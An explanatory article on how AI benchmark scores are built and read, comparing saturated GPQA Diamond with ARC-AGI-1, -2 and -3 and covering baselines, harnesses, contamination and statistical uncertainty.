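# Benchmark saturation and diverging scores: GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-3 and what AI benchmarks measure

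## What a benchmark score is, and the two scores in question

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores influence press coverage, investment and regulation. The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most advanced general-purpose model in early 2026, correctly answered 94.3% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). It scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, when the benchmark launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize, which makes the games, had found untrained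 people who could solve every one of them.

ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, in an entry for 17 November 2026 that covers the Astra and Sol versions of the model. Scores near zero therefore describe the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) of spring 2026, and the gap can now be studied from its appearance to its closing.

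### How answers become a percentage

A benchmark consists of items, and on GPQA Diamond each item is a question with four possible answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, describes the procedure. The evaluator puts each question into a short template that asks for a letter as the answer. A program then searches the model's reply for that letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of the 198 questions answered correctly, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.3% is about 187 correct answers.

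Even this simple rule measures a little more than knowledge, because the format of a reply can affect its score. In its own tests, Epoch AI gives no credit for a reply in the wrong format, and three older models scored between 13% and 15% for that reason. Picking letters at random would have earned them 25%, which is the guessing rate, the score a system gets with no relevant ability. If a model knows a share of the answers and guesses the rest, its share of known answers is (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *p* is the score and *g* the guessing rate. The correction is small near the top, where 94.3% becomes 92.4%, but it turns 40% into 20%. ARC-AGI-3 has a guessing rate close to zero. Its designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in some of the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

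A model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so careful evaluators repeat the test and average the results. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Repetition cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two things a score can mean, accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Readers who want to know how good a model is at science usually want the second, which is less certain. For a score near 94% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two over a rival may only reflect which questions the test happened to include.

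Most readers then compare the score with a human baseline, a human result on the same or similar tasks. This baseline depends heavily on who took the test. *All evaluations*, a list by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives GPQA Diamond scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, though the 65% comes from a larger set of GPQA questions than the Diamond selection. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 0.26% was the result of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Gemini's was slightly higher. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline from the number of moves that successful players needed on each level, so a player who matches the baseline scores 100% by definition. The 100% is not an average score, and some of the participants' attempts failed.

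The last ingredient of a score is the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can use. A score therefore reflects the model and the harness together. On GPQA Diamond the harness is little more than the question template. When Epoch AI varied the template and the sampling settings for one open model, the score moved between 74% and 80%, and it moved about as much between runs with identical settings. In a game that lasts hundreds of moves, the harness determines how much of its earlier reasoning a model can still use, which can change the score greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September 2026 model's best results in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which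 uses the provider's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and summarising long histories.

### Ceilings, floors and leaked questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that the benchmark no longer separates them. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark in the ARC series, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in ARC Prize's table all score 98.5%. GPQA Diamond has reached a similar point. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking from September 2026, the top three models are within 0.75 percentage points of each other, or about one and a half questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still held first place more than six months after its release. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

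*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 text benchmarks. It compared the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models on each benchmark with the gap that chance alone could produce. This definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, so a benchmark can still rank models reliably after they pass the human baseline, and models can bunch together while still far below it.

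Scores also bunch at the floor, the bottom of a scale, where weak and middling systems all score about the same. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second ARC benchmark, reports that OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both scored 3.0% on it, after scoring 53.0% and 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The paper advises against reading anything into scores below 5%, because a lucky pattern match can produce them. The four frontier models in The Decoder's launch report on ARC-AGI-3 all scored between 0.00% and 0.37%, so their order is very little evidence of which played better. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on an online forum, compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range.

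Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can let a model recall answers it was supposed to work out. Companies rarely publish their training data, so contamination is hard to prove, but evidence of it sometimes appears. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It does not show that the model had seen the particular puzzles on the test.

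The usual defence is a held-out set of items that the benchmark's makers don't publish. GPQA Diamond has a public test set, so every evaluator uses the same published questions, and developers can see them too. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize shows only to models it tests through an outside interface, and 55 private games that it keeps for its competition. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. But holding items back may help less than evaluators hope. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones, so they could have detected only a large effect.

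### Why the two percentages share no unit

The 94.3% on GPQA Diamond is the share of questions answered correctly. The 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how many moves the model makes. A model earns credit for each level it finishes but loses credit steeply for every move beyond the human baseline. In an example from ARC Prize's documentation, a model that needs 20 moves on a level with a baseline of 10 gets 25% for that level, and a model that needs 100 gets 1%. A model could in principle finish every level of every game and still have a low score. On GPQA Diamond, a correct answer earns full credit however long the model took to find it.

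Very different performances can produce the same ARC-AGI-3 score. Suppose that all 55 semi-private games had five levels, as in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's own examples, where the first level carries one fifteenth of a game's weight. A model that cleared only the first level of three games, using as many moves as the human baseline, would score 0.36%. So would a model that worked out five unfamiliar games from start to finish but used five times as many moves as the baseline. Gemini's 0.37% is compatible with either performance, and only recordings of its play could show which is closer.

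The two tests also have different baselines for guessing and for human performance. Random guessing scores about 25% on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Human performance is defined as 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but is well below 100% on GPQA Diamond. It is therefore meaningless to subtract one score from the other, or to claim that Gemini was about 250 times better at science than at games. Each score can still be compared with its own human baseline. In spring 2026, Gemini scored above the experts on GPQA Diamond and far below ordinary players on ARC-AGI-3.

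The unit of a score can change even within one benchmark. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best of ten first-time players as its baseline. In April 2026 it switched to a mid-ranked successful player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the stricter baseline had let one unlucky early choice dominate a player's score. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The revised paper puts Opus ahead, with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%.

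### Candidate explanations for the gap

A model could score near the top of one benchmark and at the bottom of another for several reasons, and more than one may apply. ARC Prize's interpretation in March 2026 was that the models could follow instructions but lacked the ability to explore an unfamiliar situation and learn from it as people do. Researchers who agree that the models lacked an ability may still disagree about which one. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), for instance, attributes the difficulty to perceiving the games, which a model receives as grids of numbers, rather than to planning the moves.

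In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that ARC Prize's deliberately plain harness had held its model back. The forum user momom2 objected to the scoring rule in *momom2's Shortform*, arguing that it guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them so severely that the result is nearly pass or fail.

The games may also simply have been harder for the models of the time than the science questions were. If so, both tests measure much the same general ability at different levels of difficulty, and a modest improvement in that ability could raise a near-zero score very quickly. The choice of games may also explain the difference. ARC Prize included a game only if it tested as easy for humans, and a benchmark built from tasks that are easy for people and hard for models will show a wide gap between them when it is released, whatever the models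 can do elsewhere.

Training aimed at the test would explain high scores better than low ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do this without seeing any held-out items. The developer would have a model generate and solve many similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. A new format such as ARC-AGI-3 would then start with low scores because nobody had trained for it, and later gains could come from practice with the format, broader improvement in the models, or both.

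## GPQA Diamond: how models passed the human experts

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but other capable people could not, even with a search engine and plenty of time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, scored 39%, well below the specialists. Ten months later a newer model beat a group of specialists, and by 2026 the best models made so few mistakes that most of them could be due to faulty questions.

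### How specialists wrote and filtered the questions

The question writers held doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for them. For each question, the writer provided four possible answers and an explanation of the correct one. A second specialist in the same field then tried to answer it and commented on any problems. The writer revised the question once, and another specialist tried the revised version. Rein's team used these attempts to test both the questions and the specialists. If specialists working separately choose the writer's intended answer, the question probably has a single correct answer.

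Three skilled people from outside the field then attempted each question. They could use the web freely, and Rein's team offered them large bonuses for correct answers. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average but got only 34% right, 9 points above random guessing. The project cost about $120,000, with pay of almost $100 an hour, which helps explain why the benchmark is small. The main version has 448 questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

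GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 GPQA questions. Rein's team kept a question if both specialists chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. In addition, no more than one of the three non-experts could answer correctly, according to Vals AI's summary of the rule. Three people guessing at random would meet that condition on 84% of questions, so it cannot by itself show that a question is hard to look up.

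Vals AI displays a sample question that asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell apart two quantum states, one lasting a billionth of a second and the other ten times as long. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy uncertainty of about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, this is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. Someone who knows which principle applies can do the calculation in a minute, but a search engine is little help in working out which principle to use. Other questions depend on knowing how people in a field work. In one of the examples that evaluators show to models before the test, a chemist complains that two compounds are "on top of each other". The solver has to recognise that the chemist is talking about chromatography, a method of separating substances,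 and infer that the compounds have similar polarity.

### Four figures for the human experts

Published comparisons use at least four figures for expert performance on GPQA. The lowest, 65%, is how often specialists agreed with the question's writer before any questions were filtered out. Some disagreements came from specialists' mistakes and others from bad questions. Rein's team read the specialists' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement adds almost 9 points (a quarter of 35) and gives the second figure, 74%. This is closer to an estimate of the share of questions with an agreed answer than to a score any expert achieved, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as expert accuracy after flawed questions were removed.

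The figure of about 70% comes from OpenAI, which in 2024 recruited its own specialists with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its new model, o1, had surpassed them. *Nature* gave the specialists' score as just under 70%, in a passage reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. A later OpenAI paper, *FrontierScience* by Wang, Lin and colleagues, instead credits a 70% expert baseline to Rein's 2023 paper.

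R&D World reports that the highest figure, 81.2%, appears in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. It is the original specialists' accuracy on the Diamond questions, which were chosen using those same specialists' answers. Suppose every specialist had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly and all the questions were equally good. Two specialists would both be right on 42% of the questions. If a benchmark kept only those questions, its recorded expert accuracy would be 100%, though a new specialist would still score 65% on it. Diamond also includes some questions that one specialist got wrong through a demonstrable mistake. If a quarter of wrong answers are such mistakes, as in the full collection, the same assumptions give a recorded accuracy of 89%. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole rise from 65% to 81%, although removing bad questions presumably raised the experts'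 true accuracy as well.

OpenAI's specialists had no part in choosing the questions, so this effect does not apply to their score of just under 70%. That score is the best available estimate of how a new specialist would do on Diamond, though OpenAI's announcement gave neither the number of participants nor their time limit. The choice of baseline also changes the date at which models passed the experts. In September 2024, o1 scored 77.3%, which was above the score of OpenAI's specialists but below the 81.2% baseline. Models passed the higher baseline that December, when OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for o3.

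### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Most of the improvement came early. GPT-4o, which OpenAI used as its comparison for o1, scored 50.6%. o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, scored almost 27 points higher. The gain was uneven across subjects. o1 answered 92.8% of the physics questions correctly, but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, where GPT-4o had scored 40.2%. OpenAI's announcement compared o1 with the specialists only on the test as a whole, and o1's lead there depended heavily on its physics score.

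In 2025 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and xAI scored between 85% and 88%. GPT-5.2 scored 92% that December, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% in Google's own report and 95.45% in Vals AI's test. By October 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%.

The best score rose by about 76 correct answers in the ten months from GPT-4 to o1, and by eight or nine over a similar period from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. The later gain looks larger when measured by errors, because the share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from 8% to 3.7%. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to faults in the test, though, so not all of them can be counted against the models.

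### Faulty questions and the likely ceiling

Rein's team estimated that up to 26% of the unfiltered questions had no agreed answer. The Diamond rule should have removed most of these, but it could not remove a question if a specialist chose the writer's answer for a wrong reason. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 20 specialists review all 198 Diamond questions and their solutions. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the new specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, an original checker had also expressed doubt.

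If the answer key is wrong on all seven, a model that always answers correctly would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. This estimate could be too high or too low. The specialists worked from a rewritten version of the original explanation, which may have led them to accept answers they would not have reached alone. Also, a disagreement between two specialists does not prove that the key is wrong.

A statistical method finds a similar number of suspect questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It flags six of the 165 Diamond questions it covers. Weaker models answer these almost at random, while stronger models choose the same "wrong" option. The paper treats the official answers as correct because only specialists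 could overrule them. It suggests that the questions contain well-made traps, though a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, missing about seven questions. Recchia and colleagues marked seven as unreliable, but the totals don't show whether these are the same questions. A model can also be marked right on a faulty question by working out what the writer meant. One physics question misuses a technical term and misstates a formula, yet a specialist who checked it said a solver could have found the intended answer by ruling out the alternatives. Scoring above the ceiling set by sound questions therefore shows some skill at guessing writers' intentions, which is useful but different from skill at graduate-level science.

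Vals AI has archived the benchmark, citing saturation, and no longer runs it on new models. Of the 138 entries in its final ranking, 26 scored above 90%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, came fourth with 94.44%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which cost more than ten times as much per word of input or output. A customer choosing between the two would learn very little from their GPQA scores.

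### What 198 questions can distinguish

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. The standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/198), or 1.7 points at 94%, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 91% to 97%. If two models with scores near 94% answered separate sets of 198 questions, one would have to lead by almost 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

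Models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. One model or the other would win all five out of five by chance about 6% of the time, and all six out of six about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a model therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or 3 points, even if it wins every question on which the two differ. Usually each model wins some, so the lead has to be larger. The top 15 entries in Vals AI's ranking are all within five and a half questions of first place, so the differences between their scores are too small to rank them.

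Test conditions can change a score much more than sampling error does. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82 of the 198 questions correctly, or 41%, about the level of GPT-4 in 2023. The testers had limited each reply to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), and the model often ran out of space before it gave an answer. They counted the 103 replies with no readable answer as wrong. Of the other 95, 86% were correct. The testers then raised the limit and asked the unanswered questions again.

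Companies choose the test conditions for the scores they publish, and they may choose flattering ones. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with scores from its own tests.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
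| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The comparison rules out large exaggerations for these models, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it could only detect overstatements of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. Excluding Mistral, whose figure came from an outside evaluator it endorsed, six of the seven companies reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI found, and the average difference across all seven was about 1 point. This may be chance or a mild tendency to report results from favourable settings. Because both sides used the same questions, comparing the results question by question could detect smaller differences.

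Majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer, is a legitimate way to raise scores. With 64 attempts per question, GPT-4o's score rose from 50.6% to 56.1%, and the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, rose from 73.3% to 78.3%. OpenAI published the scores with and without voting. Epoch AI found no sign that any company in its comparison had passed off a majority-vote score as an ordinary one.

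### What "above human experts" means

These uncertainties don't change the basic result, because a score of 94% is 13 points above even the highest expert baseline. A frontier model answers short, self-contained questions with four options and a known answer correctly more often than a specialist in the relevant field working alone, which no model could do in 2023. It does so across three sciences, while each specialist answered questions in only one field.

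The comparison is much weaker evidence of ability in scientific work. Only the final letter is graded, so a model gets full credit for a correct choice even if it reasoned badly or had seen the published question before. The answer options also help. In the question about energy levels, for example, a solver needs only the right order of magnitude. The specialists took the test without the colleagues, reference works and extra days that they might use for a problem at work. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that o1 was more proficient only "in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", a qualification that people have since often left out when describing AI as "PhD-level".

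Scientists also spend much of their time on problems that take longer than a multiple-choice question and have no list of answers. In December 2025, OpenAI released FrontierScience, a benchmark meant to be closer to that work. Wang and colleagues divided it into 100 short-answer problems in the style of the international science olympiads, written by former medallists and team coaches, and 60 research tasks written by working scientists and doctoral candidates. Each research task should take a researcher at least three to five hours. In a typical one, the model must analyse how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule alters its electronic structure and reactivity, and how a chemist could make the change.

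GPT-5.2, which had scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks. The drop to 25% partly reflects weaker performance on open-ended work. OpenAI examined failed attempts and found errors of logic and calculation, false statements and misunderstandings of specialised concepts. The scoring was also stricter. Another model, GPT-5, graded each research answer against a ten-point list of requirements, and only answers with at least seven points counted as correct. Models also could not gain credit by guessing among four options, as they can on GPQA Diamond. The scientists had discarded or rewritten tasks on which OpenAI's internal models did well, which lowers the scores of OpenAI's models by design. With only 60 tasks, the 25% has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points. OpenAI noted that the benchmark does not test inventing new hypotheses or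 working with experimental equipment, so the 25% does not measure how much of scientific research GPT-5.2 could do.

### Research calculations in October 2026

Those scores are a year old, and models have since become much better at long scientific problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex software with web access and the ability to write and run programs, solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

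One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, a point in its evolution that physicists use to study what happens to the information inside it. A published paper covers a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem requires the answer in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

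Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. After consulting the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions and the model's answers were correct. Its one real failure was a problem that no model solved. That problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and it depends on a loose reading of the wording. Without web access, the model still solved 46 problems. Many of these depend on formulas from specialised papers, so it had evidently memorised a good deal of the research literature.

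*TheoPhysEval* separates models that GPQA Diamond cannot. Gemini 3.8 Flash is just 1 point behind GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis's GPQA ranking, but it solved only 34 of the 50 physics problems. GLM 5.3 scored 88% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's test and solved 21. The strongest models, however, nearly saturated *TheoPhysEval* from the start, even though its problems take an expert up to a day. Epoch AI had argued in May 2026 that the usual kind of reasoning benchmark, made up of text-only problems that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours, was obsolete.

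The rise from 25% on FrontierScience's research tasks to 98% on *TheoPhysEval* does not measure ten months' progress, because the two tests differ. The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* have numerical answers that a program can check, the models had tools, and Chandra and colleagues kept problems even when models could solve them. They also ran each model only once per setting, and with 50 problems a score of 98% is statistically consistent with a true success rate of about 90%. No panel of physicists took the whole test, so the comparison with humans relies on estimates of how long experts would take.

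Even so, GPT-6 Astra's result covers much more of a physicist's work than a GPQA score does. But the work it covers begins only after someone has turned a physical question into a calculation with a definite answer. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, models in autumn 2026 were poor at the earlier stages. The models proposed problems that physicists would find uninteresting, and when a problem proved too hard, they seldom found a simpler one that was still worth solving. The physicists had no measurements to support this and acknowledged that other researchers might have had different experiences.

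## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: two earlier rises from near zero

GPQA's questions favour people who have studied a science for years. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark meant to be equally new to everyone who took it. Language models up to and including GPT-4o in 2024 scored 5% or less on it. When ARC Prize published the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, models again scored near zero at first. The best models now score above 95% on both, and researchers disagree about how much of the rise came from better reasoning rather than practice with this kind of puzzle.

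### Chollet's theory of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Researchers had usually judged AI systems by their skill at some task, such as chess, but a developer can raise that skill for almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A program trained on millions of chess games may play superbly and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore argued that a test of intelligence has to take account of what the system knew and practised beforehand.

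His formal definition averages over a range of tasks. For a single task on which a system reaches a given level of skill, and leaving out the weights, it comes down to a ratio:

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training examples teach. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer examples is more intelligent.

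Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest computer program that can do a job. No general method can calculate that length, so the ratio can't be used directly to score a test. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, which reflects efficiency only if the test-takers have similar knowledge and practice. Chollet therefore used puzzles that require only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry, which children typically have before the age of four. He also gave each puzzle its own rule, so that preparing for it should be impossible.

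*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. For example, someone could be quick at grid puzzles but slow to learn a language or a trade.

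### A grid puzzle and its score

In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a grid contains coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and other shapes that also have holes. The solver has to count the holes in each of the other shapes and give it the colour of the rectangle with the same number. The solver gets no instructions, only a few demonstrations, each a pair of grids before and after the change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

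The answer is a complete output grid of up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an attempt wrong. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, since even a 10-by-10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible colourings. People see the grids as coloured squares, and ARC Prize gives them to language models as rows of digits.

### ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to the o3 preview

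The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations. All the entries together solved 49%, mostly by similar brute-force search. *ARC-AGI-2* acknowledges that nearly half of the original private puzzles may therefore have measured computing power more than the kind of reasoning Chollet wanted to test.

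Language models did worse than these search programs. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up their models more than 10,000-fold in between. The best score from any method was still about 34% in early 2024. Entrants in that year's competition raised it to 55.5%, largely through test-time training, in which a system keeps adjusting its model's weights during the test, using the demonstrations given with each puzzle.

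In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second setting used about 172 times as much computing power to solve 12 more puzzles. ARC Prize now puts the costs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper gives older estimates of $200 and $20,000. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5.

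Chollet considered the result a breakthrough. In his view, earlier language models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had learned, while o3 could combine them in new ways during the test by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. He also said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

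OpenAI had trained the preview model on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so it could not tell how much of the score came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with ARC. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but it was a different model, so comparing the two scores does not separate these effects either.

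Costs fell quickly afterwards. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% about a year later for $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the cost of the o3 preview's more expensive run. The paper attributes most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95%

ARC Prize had been working on a replacement, ARC-AGI-2, since 2021 and released it in March 2025. The new benchmark has the same format but more complicated rules. Some puzzles combine several rules, and others have steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. In one, the solver has to stack shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines. People could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, but took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a new one.

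In the *ARC-AGI-2* paper's results from May 2025, no system scored above 3%. The program that won the 2024 competition scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 56% on ARC-AGI-1. The table shows the best scores from then on. The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), the February 2026 figures from Vahdati and colleagues, and the later ones from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score (%) |
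|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 |

Most of the rise took nine months. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so the difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 is a single puzzle.

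The Decoder described both benchmarks as effectively saturated in March 2026 and attributed this mostly to harnesses. The clearest example is the company Poetiq's harness, which has a model propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) expected AI companies to build similar loops into their own commercial systems. If they did, later scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from the underlying models.

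ARC Prize also ran a competition on ARC-AGI-2 under much tighter limits. In 2025 each entry had 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. Entries had no internet access, which ruled out GPT, Claude and other models that run on a company's servers. The team NVARC won with 24.03% on the private puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues concluded that high accuracy on such puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem, while high efficiency still required new scientific ideas.

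Thirteen months after that competition closed, the efficiency gap had narrowed greatly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best offline entry scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85%. Yi-Chia Chen built the winning system with Austria's Fields Model Initiative, using open-source AI, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Better open models probably account for at least part of the jump from 24%. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is well above the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of hidden puzzles.

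### Do people score 100% or 53%?

ARC Prize lists a human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2, meaning that each puzzle was solved by at least one person. A critic on an online forum, working from ARC Prize's own data, put the average score among people who tried the puzzles at 53% or lower.

ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in San Diego, who worked alone in 90-minute sessions for $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts, and the 100% means that every puzzle met this condition. For puzzles with more than one test grid, solving one grid was enough at this stage, although the *ARC-AGI-2* paper adds that two testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets.

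This figure is useful because if ordinary people can solve every puzzle without training, a model's failure can't be blamed on impossible puzzles or missing specialist knowledge. But no one person is known to have achieved this score. It counts every puzzle that at least two of several people solved, while a model has to solve them all itself. The two-person rule also lets in some very hard puzzles by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a certain puzzle and nine people tried it, at least two would succeed about 26% of the time.

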